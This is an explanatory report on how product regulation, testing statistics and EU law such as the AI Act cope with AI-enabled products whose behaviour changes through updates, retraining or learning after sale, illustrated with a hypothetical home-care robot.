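# Regulating AI-enabled products whose behaviour keeps changing after sale

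## Products that keep changing after they are approved

Product regulation determines which goods companies may sell and on what conditions. It covers nearly all manufactured goods, from toys to pacemakers. Lund (2023) notes in *Innovation, AI, Technical Regulation and Trade*, a report for Sweden's National Board of Trade, that lawmakers wrote most of these rules for goods with mechanical, electrical or chemical properties. An engineer could measure those properties in one unit and expect much the same results from the next unit, or from the same unit a year later.

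Many of these goods now run on software, and some of that software is artificial intelligence (AI). This is usually machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from data, a process called training, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A manufacturer can replace the software over the internet long after the sale, so the machine in a customer's home may behave differently from the one that passed the tests, even though it looks the same and carries the same label.

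A hypothetical but plausible home-care robot fetches things, reminds its elderly owner to take her tablets, watches for falls through a camera and phones her daughter if it detects one. To interpret speech, it sends recordings to a language model that another company runs on its own servers.

### Four steps, and the stable product behind them

In the EU, the robot would reach the market through a sequence that Lund calls "linear and mechanistic". The law sets essential requirements, technical standards add the detail, somebody checks the product against them, and public authorities then police products on sale.

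Essential requirements are broad, mandatory rules, such as the rule that a robot must not injure the people around it. They only make sense relative to a product's intended purpose, meaning the use, users and setting for which the manufacturer says it is meant. That purpose is easy to define for a kettle, but experts told Lund that companies seldom design general-purpose software for one use and will put it wherever there is a business case, including in medical devices. In Britain, a more basic difficulty was that the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 neither included nor excluded software in their definition of a product, as the consultancy CSES pointed out to the government's product safety office in its *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021).

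Technical standards turn those aims into figures and test methods, such as a limit on how hard the robot's arm may press against a person. Committees of companies and other interested parties write them. Compliance is voluntary, but in the EU it is a recognised way of showing that a product meets the law. A standard is useful when many products are similar and stay similar for longer than the committee takes to write it. Software is less likely to meet these conditions, because companies increasingly tailor it to particular customers and revise it more often than committees meet.

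Conformity assessment is the check, by the manufacturer or an independent body, that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. It can involve testing, inspection or certification. It assumes that if one robot passes, others of the same design will too, and that they will keep passing. Lund shows the limits of this assumption most clearly with cybersecurity certificates, which identify a product's weaknesses on the day of the assessment but do not guarantee its security afterwards.

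Public authorities carry out market surveillance to find and correct non-compliant products already on the market. Inspectors look at the product, read its documentation and sometimes test it. This works if the product still matches its documentation. A robot that an inspector buys in March may be running different software by April, and the change won't be visible from the outside.

Products have always changed after approval. Lifts, machinery and vehicles wear out, and authorities have long monitored them in use. But wear affects each unit separately and in a direction engineers can predict, whereas one software change can alter every robot of a model on the same night. Countries also differ in who certifies that a product complies. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) contrasts type approval in the EU, Japan and South Korea, where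 officials approve a vehicle design before sale, with Canada, where manufacturers certify their own compliance. Under either system, someone vouches for the product at one moment. But the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which opened a project on products with embedded AI in 2023, noted in eTrade for all's *UNECE to discuss challenges of products with integrated artificial intelligence* that such a product may conform when it enters the market and stop conforming as it learns.

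### How behaviour changes, and who knows about it

Learning is only one way a product's behaviour can change after sale. For a regulator, it is often more useful to distinguish these changes by who can notice them than by the technique behind them.

| Route | What happens to the robot | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's update | An over-the-air update (a software change sent remotely) makes the arm move faster | The manufacturer; the owner, if a notice appears; an authority, if a rule obliges the manufacturer to report it |
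| Retraining | The manufacturer trains the fall detector again on new recordings and sends out the result | The manufacturer knows that the detector is new, but knows its new errors only as far as it has tested for them |
| Online learning | The robot adjusts its own model during use, from the data it meets in this one home | Possibly nobody, unless the robot logs the adjustments and someone reads the log |
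| Replacement of a remote model | The company behind the speech service switches to a new version | That company; the manufacturer, if the contract provides for notice |
| Alteration by a user or third party | A grandson installs an app that lets the robot unlock the front door | The grandson and perhaps the app's developer |
| Changed environment | The owner starts to use a walking frame, an object rare in the detector's training data | The household sees the frame, but has no reason to connect it with the detector |
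| Attack | An intruder takes over the camera through a flaw in the software | The intruder, who has every reason to keep quiet |

The manufacturer's own updates are the easiest case, but even then the manufacturer may not know everything that has changed. According to Lund, modern software comes out of hundreds or even thousands of delivery chains, and several companies may be working on the same open-source component at once. A manufacturer can therefore send out changes that nobody on its staff wrote.

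When engineers retrain the detector, they can list the recordings they added, but no line of code shows what it will now do differently, so they have to test it to find out. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical device regulator separates changes to the algorithm from changes that come only from new training data. Complex models are also opaque, and CSES warned that tracking down a fault in one can be slow and expensive.

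After a year of online learning, ten thousand robots built to one design will have become slightly different products, so a test on one of them is weak evidence about the rest. If a robot has an accident, the investigator needs its state at that moment, which may no longer exist.

An inspection of the robot's own software would not detect a change made on someone else's server, and the version number would stay the same. In the short edition of National Board of Trade Sweden's *Innovation, AI, Technical Regulation and Trade* (2023), people in the medical device sector explain that third parties often produce such software and manage its operation, which makes a clear division of responsibilities essential. Phone companies similarly complained that add-ons from outside developers put many aspects of compliance beyond their control.

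A change in a product's environment can lower its performance even when its software stays the same. Engineers use the term "drift" for a shift over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A register of software versions would not show this, so someone has to measure how well the fall detector works in real homes, which requires finding out about the falls it missed.

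Some attacks also leave the software unchanged. CSES describes an experiment in which researchers wore specially printed multicoloured glasses and a face recognition system misidentified them as other people with high confidence. Other attacks rewrite the software, and these can affect many machines because attackers who can exploit a flaw in one robot can usually exploit it in all of them.

### Safety, security, privacy and resilience

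Whether a change is an improvement depends on what one is trying to protect. Traditionally this was safety, meaning that a product should pose no unacceptable risk to people, property or the environment when used as intended. Lund distinguishes safety, which concerns what the product may do to its surroundings, from security, which concerns what outsiders may do to the product. An arm that grips too hard is a safety fault, while an unprotected connection to the camera is a security fault even if nobody exploits it.

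Privacy concerns what data the robot collects about people and who may see and use it. It can be violated without any intruder, for example if the manufacturer sells bedroom footage to advertisers. Resilience is the ability of a product, and of services that depend on it, to keep working through a failure, outage or attack, or to recover afterwards. It matters more once products become part of larger systems. If a town's home-care service runs on these robots, a failed server affects the town, not just one household.

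Now suppose the manufacturer moves the fall detector from the robot to its own servers, which have room for a larger model. Safety improves because the new detector catches falls that the old one missed, but privacy worsens because the video now leaves the bedroom. Resilience also worsens, because fall detection now fails whenever the broadband does. CSES gives the simpler example of a connected fire alarm that loses its connection and never warns anyone. Security could improve or worsen. Attackers have a new connection to target and stored footage to steal, but the manufacturer can repair one server more quickly than ten thousand robots.

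An authority responsible only for safety might well approve this update, and could defend that decision. But the aims overlap. If a woman falls during an outage, both resilience and safety have failed. A real product showed a similar overlap in 2019, when European authorities ordered the recall of a children's smartwatch whose app exchanged unencrypted data with its server. This security flaw left children's location histories and phone numbers open to strangers.

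EU law also splits these aims between different kinds of legislation. Safety requirements are mostly in laws for particular sectors, such as medical devices or vehicles, while rules on data, cybersecurity and AI apply across sectors. Lund doubted that regulators were always clear about which aim a given rule served, and warned that cross-sector laws could mix different meanings of "risk" and "safety". The robot example suggests that this is a practical problem as well as a drafting one. Unless a requirement's aim is stated, nobody can tell whether an update that helps one aim and harms another complies with it.

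### The Swedish report of 2023

The National Board of Trade, the Swedish government agency for international trade and the EU's internal market, was as worried about trade barriers as about accidents when it took up the subject. Heidi Lund, a senior adviser there, wrote the report with two legal advisers. They read the literature and interviewed companies, business organisations, regulators and technical experts in three sectors that already used AI: mobile phones, medical devices and vehicles (in practice, trucks). Contributors included Apple, Google, Scania, Volvo Group, the radiotherapy company Elekta, and the Swedish agencies for medical products and transport.

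The problem differed by sector. For phones, it was the long supply chain. Medical device companies could not tell from EU law when self-learning software had changed enough to need a new certificate. Truck makers had to ask whether a connected vehicle could still comply several years after its type approval, given remote updates and cyberthreats. The interviewees did not accept that adding AI automatically made a product more dangerous, and Lund agreed. According to the report, the hard part is tracing what has changed over a product's life, and with what effect.

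Its best-known conclusion, which follows from this, is that digital intelligence "will never be fully controllable" and that regulators should plan accordingly. The argument is roughly that software defines what the product does, and the software changes constantly. Large accidents come to light through reporting duties or the press, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator may notice a subtle error in a treatment plan or a steering correction. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a product is working properly because no one has reported a problem.

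That seems right, but it is a judgement based on interviews, not a measurement, and elsewhere in the report Lund writes only that digital innovation "may never" be fully controllable. The argument from invisible errors also doesn't show how common they are, because nobody can count errors they cannot see. Two years earlier, CSES found few real cases of harm from AI in consumer goods and offered several explanations, which the available evidence could not distinguish: the products were still simple, manufacturers had already taken care over safety, or investigators struggled to see what part the AI had played.

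One of the two practical recommendations the Board drew from its conclusion was continuous compliance, the aim of checking throughout a product's life, not only at approval, that it still meets the requirements. The Board intended this to supplement market surveillance, not replace it. It asked for better traceability and for more money and expertise at the authorities, but left the tools and methods to the agencies responsible for each sector.

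The other proposal was that regulators should learn to track significant changes. The short edition from the National Board of Trade Sweden defines these as changes decisive for safety, security, privacy and resilience. This is broader than the EU's legal test of a "substantial modification", the kind of change that makes a product count as new. Tracking only significant changes also implies that nobody can follow every change. The report's rule of thumb deserves more attention: regulators should regulate only what someone can verify, because otherwise companies do not know what to comply with and customers do not know what they have bought.

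In *Digital innovation creates challenges for technical regulation* (2023), the National Board of Trade Sweden acknowledges that three sectors cannot represent all industrial goods, that it did not broadly analyse risks or safety gaps, and that it relied largely on what interviewees said. Companies that expected a new law had some reason to emphasise how confusing it was. The Board published the report on 16 February 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act, so the report's criticisms of that law apply to a draft.

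Lund also reports that the AI in trucks and medical devices has to be properly set when the product is launched, and that human monitoring is the rule. If that still holds, the constant change that worried the Board comes mainly from updates, suppliers, surroundings and attackers, and much less from self-learning machines.

### Which products learn during use

It still holds for vehicles, and the 2026 rules are consistent with it. In June a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. According to Sandhu and colleagues, lawyers at the Canadian firm Bennett Jones, the regulations cover systems that can carry out the whole task of driving within defined conditions, including those that still need a human ready to take over. Their summary lists a "prohibition on self-modifying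 AI", but they explain it more mildly, writing that the framework "assumes" the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. Unlike a prohibition, which an authority can enforce, an assumption may only mark where the rules stop being adequate. On either reading, a manufacturer seeking approval has to present a system whose driving does not change by itself. Learning that does not affect the driving, such as remembering a preferred cabin temperature, seems to fall outside the restriction.

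The binding version was not yet in force when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of its adoption on 30 July, and it will not bind countries that object. Industry practice hardly depends on it, though. At a UN session in September 2022, the delegate of the carmakers' international association accepted that new versions of AI software relevant to type approval must also be approved, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*. Draft UN guidance from 2023, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would require renewed certification for software updates to AI functions that significantly modify certified functions. Cars change a good deal after sale, but their driving functions change through the release of new versions.

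Most medical AI systems now in use remain effectively locked, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer care. A locked model always gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version.

The reasons for locking models differ from country to country. China does not allow adaptive learning in devices in clinical use, and *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, which covers 2015 to 2025, finds that the Chinese and Japanese regulators both tend to approve locked versions. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that the EU has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that learn after deployment, and suggests that manufacturers may freeze their models as a result. *Who moved my scan?* reports that many healthcare AI systems in the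 United States have their learning function turned off from the day of deployment, because leaving it on could mean applying for approval again.

American manufacturers have the technology for learning devices but switch the learning off to avoid a procedure, so an easier procedure could bring these devices to market fairly quickly. In China, the rule would have to change first. Meanwhile, a locked model will repeat the same mistake on the same kind of patient until the next release. But the people who told the Swedish Board that medical AI should not adapt "on-the-job" were concerned about changes reaching patients before anyone had checked them.

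Learning in use is most likely to be found in consumer goods, but the evidence for it is also poorest there. CSES gave two possible examples in 2021. Robot vacuum cleaners map a home and remember an efficient route, and Apple said that Face ID would refine its stored data as the owner used it. But CSES was not sure that the models in such products were still learning after sale. The European Commission had described AI in products as normally "frozen" before sale, and several manufacturers told CSES that their products had not changed much after reaching the market. Part of the uncertainty is about what counts as learning. A vacuum cleaner that stores a floor plan has acquired new data, but it may still detect a staircase exactly as it did when it left the factory.

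The 2021 findings are a poor guide to what household products do now, because this market changes a lot in five years. If the home-care robot's manufacturer sells it as a medical device for detecting falls, it will very probably ship with a locked detector. If it is sold as a household helper instead, the evidence shows no equally settled practice of keeping its learning switched off.

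## What testing before sale can and cannot establish

The Swedish Board concluded that digital intelligence will never be fully controllable. This could mean that nobody can predict everything a product will do, that nobody can verify that it will always behave acceptably, or that nobody can correct it once it has misbehaved. These claims call for different policies. If nobody could correct a faulty robot, it would be sensible to keep it off the market. If people can correct it but cannot foresee every fault, regulators should mainly make sure that someone finds the faults and fixes them quickly.

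### Prediction, verification and correction

Unpredictability is easy to demonstrate. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained groups of five chest X-ray models that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. Scores within a group still differed by up to 0.056 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a regulator seldom needs a prediction for every case. An engineer can be sure that the home-care robot's arm will never press harder than its motor allows, even though nobody can predict how the robot will answer every remark its owner makes.

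Whether a product can be verified depends on the claim and the confidence required. Verification is often feasible when the target is modest, or for a simple part that engineers designed to be easy to check. Testing alone would take impractically long for the most demanding safety targets, and no general method can replace testing.

A manufacturer can repair ten thousand robots overnight through the same connection it uses to alter them, unless the fault is on another company's server or the manufacturer has gone out of business. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that nobody can correct these products. The Board's own argument was about the difficulty of noticing errors. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs and occasionally make a system less reliable, so repairs also need to be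 tested.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Suppose a regulator allows the robot's arm at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of use, and the manufacturer wants to show by testing that the arm meets this limit. If the chance of failure in one trial is p, the chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so that many trials without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p.

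As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were worse than the limit, a test run with this few failures would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe enough. The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the test conditions resemble real use.

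To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more than once per 100,000 hours, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. Fifty prototypes running day and night would take 250 days to accumulate those hours, while 1,000 robots in customers' homes, each working 10 hours a day, would take 30 days. But if the manufacturer updates the software every 14 days, each version accumulates only 140,000 hours before the next one replaces it and the count restarts. Even if no failures occur in that time, the manufacturer can be only about 75% confident that the version meets the limit. At 95% confidence, it can show only that the version fails no more than once per 47,000 hours, which is about twice the permitted rate.

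A chance failure can make testing take even longer. A robot ten times safer than the limit has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300,000 hours, and after one failure the manufacturer needs about 474,000 hours of testing in total to make the same claim.

A larger fleet of ten thousand robots would collect 300,000 hours in three days, so frequent updates need not be a statistical problem for a mass-market product with a modest safety target. But these robots are already in people's homes, so the customers are doing the testing. The count is also valid only if someone notices the failures, because a fall that the robot does not detect and nobody reports is logged as an uneventful hour.

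When catastrophes are rare, showing that a product is safe enough soon takes an impractical amount of testing. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. According to a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the maker of an automated car would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the car does no worse. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. As early as 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical methods could not feasibly establish the reliability of software on which lives depend.

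### When an earlier version's record counts

Some standards require something close to starting again from zero after every update, which seems wasteful, especially if the update changed very little. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability and the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so. Working out how much less is difficult.

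One approach is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate (the "prior") and updates them as test results arrive. When the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can really justify. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a few statements that she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the design meets its target". She then takes the least favourable answer given by any prior consistent with those statements.

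Zhao and colleagues apply this to an automated car whose maker wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. If the assessor was already 90% sure before road testing that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough. If she was only 10% sure, she needs 476 million, more than the 275 million of the classical calculation. Moving from 90% to 95% confidence requires only enough evidence to roughly double the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1, whereas moving from 10% to 95% requires enough to multiply them by 171.

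Most of the saving therefore comes from the assessor's prior belief, which a regulator should examine at least as closely as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could be based on the record of similar designs, on simulations, or on verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car.

Suppose the maker replaces the software after those 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the first version did, because the assessor had a direct reason to believe that the first version met its target, but believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first.

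Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version lowers confidence in the new one. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's statements, the old version was very safe and the new one is mediocre. The further the old version drives without a death, the more likely it is to have been very safe, and the more weight this case receives.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that this effect disappears if the assessor can defend the stronger belief that the new version is very probably no worse than the old one, however safe the old one was. Adding an independent device that can only stop the robot's arm would usually justify this belief. Hiring better programmers to rewrite the software would not, because their software may be safer on average, but this particular old version may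 have been unusually good.

Using the old version's estimated reliability as the prior for the new version, and then updating it with new tests, can give an estimate that is too optimistic. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this can happen even if the new version is certain to be better. For example, an improvement can turn a terrible program, which testing would expose at once, into a merely bad one that passes the tests.

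No document shows what a retrained model does differently, so it is hard to defend the belief that it is still as safe as the version tested before sale. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a driving program in a simulator, saved it at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without a conventional emergency braking system that used a laser scanner to detect obstacles. In heavy traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the braking system, but 18% more often with it.

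The same braking system prevented 75% of the second-stage program's crashes but only 60% of the fifth-stage program's, because the better program's remaining mistakes were harder to correct by braking. The simulated cars were crude and crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. But it shows that a backup system tested with one version may protect later versions less well, so manufacturers have to test the combination again whenever one part of it learns.

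Old evidence may also count for less when a product's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged vehicle that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. An assessor is 90% sure that summer conditions are no worse. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so this ratio does not apply to a new version of a product.

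The old records also need enough detail to show how a system failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record a safety monitor's failures but not whether it intervened needlessly or didn't intervene when it should have. Assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they tried to be cautious. The robot's manufacturer would have the same problem if its log did not distinguish false alarms from missed falls.

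Under conservative Bayesian inference, a new version may need no testing of its own if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, or if she is 99% sure and the length of the old version's clean record falls within a certain range. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide, is stricter for vehicles. It would require some road testing of every software version, even when statistical models of past improvement predict that the version will be reliable.

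### What Rice's theorem rules out

Testing only samples a product's behaviour. Engineers could in principle prove from the program itself that it will never do something dangerous, but no tool could give a regulator the right answer for every program a manufacturer might submit. This follows from a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It applies to any yes-or-no question about what a program does, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, and it shows that no single procedure can answer such a question correctly for all programs.

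No checker can tell, for all robot software, whether it would ever exceed the limit on the arm's force. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to tell whether any given program ever finishes. One could write robot software that runs the program with the arm switched off, and then presses too hard. This software would exceed the limit only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

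The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but engineers can still verify a particular program. If the last step of the robot's software reduces any force command above the permitted maximum to that maximum, a short proof shows that no command will exceed it. A tool can also approve only the programs it can prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones. A regulator could accept this, because a manufacturer can rewrite rejected software more simply. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of aircraft systems is only tractable if engineers design the systems to suit it.

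Rice's theorem therefore gives little support to the Board's view of changing products. It applies equally to software that never changes, and engineers have verified parts of aircraft despite it. Proof has an advantage when products change often, because a manufacturer can rerun an automated proof on each new version without waiting for 300,000 hours of use.

A more serious limit is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the program must do. Engineers can write down a maximum force, but nobody has an exact mathematical definition of a fall as it appears on camera, so the manufacturer trained the detector on examples. Proof can therefore cover the robot's force limit, but confidence in its fall detector has to come from testing.

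### Forbidding changes after approval

If test evidence for one version of a product never carries over to the next, the simplest remedy is to forbid updates. American regulation of medical AI has come close to this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally required a new application for a changed model, but it now accepts some changes under a predetermined change control plan, which the agency and the manufacturer agree on in advance.

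To see how often manufacturers changed their products under this regime, Wu and colleagues identified 416 AI devices in FDA approvals up to July 2023 and looked for later approvals of the same devices. They found updates to 101 devices, but the documents reported retraining on new data for only six. More often, the manufacturer had added a function, for example by extending a fracture detector from wrists to ankles and elbows. More devices may have been retrained, because the documents for about twenty others mention better algorithms without explaining what changed, and the method misses any change made without a new approval. The market has since grown, and Kavishwar and Lotter (2026), in *FDA AI Search*, counted over 1,200 authorised AI devices in the agency's July 2025 list.

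Nearly a quarter of the devices went through approval again, mostly so that the manufacturer could sell something new. This suggests that avoiding paperwork is not the only reason manufacturers leave their models alone. Wu and colleagues suspect that manufacturers have less incentive to improve an existing model, which requires new data and expert labelling, than to add features. Making approval easier might therefore lead to less retraining than its supporters hope.

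A model can become unsafe even if it doesn't change. Wu and colleagues cite a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which performed much worse at a new hospital than its developer had reported. To study the problem, they trained research models, which were not on the market, to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, each using X-rays from one of three American hospitals. They tested each model at the other two hospitals, retrained it on 5,000 images from the new hospital, and tested it again at both the original hospital and the new one.

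A model from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland scored about 0.84 on Maryland images, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, but only 0.645 on images from a Boston hospital. Retraining raised its Boston score to 0.883 but lowered its Maryland score to 0.691. Across all six pairings, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by an average of 0.075 and lowered it at the original hospital by an average of 0.176.

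Retraining made the model more accurate in Boston but less accurate in Maryland, so neither version was the best choice for both sites. Wu and colleagues propose that regulators allow a separate version for each site. This would help with accuracy, but each version would gather evidence from only one hospital, making it harder to show a low failure rate through failure-free testing. The loss of accuracy in Maryland also depends on the retraining method. The study used a simple form of retraining on the new images alone, and mixing in old images might have preserved more of what the model had learned.

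*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper by FDA-supported researchers, proposes a way to measure this loss. It defines "retention" as an updated model's performance on earlier datasets. Low retention is a concern if the device is still meant for the kinds of patients in those datasets, but may be harmless if it isn't. An assessor who looked only at the newest data would have approved the retrained pneumothorax model for Maryland too.

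A stronger objection to freezing a product is that it could then receive no security fixes. Once attackers find a flaw, the manufacturer can only withdraw the product, disconnect it or leave its owners exposed. The law could exempt security fixes, but someone would then have to decide whether a given update is only a security fix. For example, a patch that makes a robot check each command before obeying it could also delay the movements of its arm.

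Still, keeping software stable has worked in some sectors, such as civil aviation, where evidence of safety can build up while a design stays the same. Before certification, an aircraft type might make around 1,000 test flights, far too few to establish its safety over a lifetime of service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certification only needs to justify confidence in the first six months or so, when few aircraft of the type are flying. Safe operation during those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. By 2014, the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights.

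*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops the same approach for automated vehicles, starting with a small fleet to limit the early risk. The approach works best if the vehicle changes little between stages, so a manufacturer that replaces the software every two weeks cannot simply add up the months of safe operation across versions.

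The case for locked models also rests on human supervision. A radiologist who reads every scan can catch errors that testing missed, but that benefit depends on how people work with the machine. Earlier AI systems for mammography improved cancer detection in clinical evaluations, yet Wu and colleagues report that later studies found limited benefit to women, partly because clinicians had changed how they used the systems and partly because hospitals had moved from film to digital images. Like the braking system in the driving simulation, a supervisor may also catch a smaller share of the mistakes once the easy ones are gone.

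Freezing the software is easiest to defend where surroundings change slowly and a trained person is watching, as with a scanner that is used in one hospital and has little connection to the outside world. The home-care robot is connected to the internet and works in thousands of different homes, often with nobody present who could recognise a mistake. Its manufacturer could reasonably lock the software that limits the arm's force, but would still need to update the rest.

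## Deciding whether a change is significant

If the home-care robot's manufacturer can update most of its software after sale, someone has to decide which updates need a new assessment. A new voice for the tablet reminders probably doesn't need one, but a new fall detector might. The Swedish Board defines significant changes as those decisive for safety, security, privacy and resilience. This definition covers the right concerns but gives no way to tell which changes are decisive. The EU's test of substantial modification is more exact. A company can work through it question by question, but several answers depend on what the manufacturer wrote in its own documents before the product went on sale.

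### The test in the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under the Act, the company that markets the system under its own name is the "provider", and an organisation that uses it is a "deployer".

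Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this in a marked-up text of the Act.

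To decide whether a change is substantial, a company starts with its first assessment. If it planned the change there and assessed the effects, the change is not substantial, however large it is. Merely expecting to retrain the model one day is not enough. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, planned changes in performance must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

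If a change was not planned, the company has to decide whether it affects compliance. CERRE counts new functions that bring new risks as affecting compliance, along with changes in behaviour that alter how well the system meets a requirement, for example by making it less accurate for one group of people. Because the Act's word is "affected" rather than "reduced", a literal reading could also cover an update that makes a system more accurate. That reading would discourage the improvements that regulators want.

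A change also counts as significant if it alters the product's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines that purpose as the use the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the specific context and conditions of use. A provider can therefore widen a product's purpose through an advertisement as much as through a technical manual.

If the modification is substantial, the law treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). Under EU guidance, the company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. Whoever made the modification becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b), even if they bought the system only to use it.

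The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help its successor. The July amendments to Article 25(2) specify that this help includes, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. They also add fines for companies that refuse. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Liability law determines who pays compensation if the modified product injures someone.

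The Act uses a different phrase for high-risk systems already on sale when the postponed rules start to apply. These systems come under the Act only if their design later undergoes "significant changes". According to the European Union's explanatory text, one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The amendments do not define a significant change in design. A manufacturer that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to leave an old design alone, even if a new one would be safer.

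### Definitions in other EU laws

The AI Act adapted its test from general EU product law, and other laws contain their own versions.

| Rules | What makes a change substantial | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide of 2022, for EU product law in general | The product's performance, purpose or type changes in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard changes or the risk increases; and someone supplies the product or puts it into service | Commission guidance, not binding |
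| Machinery Regulation | A definition similar to the Blue Guide's | Applies from January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, for products with digital elements | The change affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements, or alters the intended purpose | Main duties apply from December 2027 |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | The first assessment did not foresee the change, and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

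CERRE condenses the Blue Guide's three conditions, all of which must hold, into a rule of thumb: a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. Under this rule, a software update that only makes a machine safer is maintenance. The AI Act is less clear on this point, although its preamble links it to the same tradition as the Blue Guide.

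Which definition of substantial modification applies to the home-care robot depends on whether the manufacturer sells it as a machine or as a medical device. In July 2026, lawmakers moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's provisions, including Articles 25 and 43, do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. If the manufacturer sells the robot as a machine, the machinery definition determines whether a new arm controller is a substantial modification. If it sells the robot as a medical device, it may have to apply the AI Act's definition as well as the medical device rules.

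The Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products whether or not they contain AI. Its definition of substantial modification makes no explicit exception for planned changes, but the Commission's draft guidance introduced one by basing the test on whether a software update creates new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. According to CERRE, the relevant factors in the draft include whether the update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding. It covers substantial modification and, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, contains 67 practical examples across all its topics.

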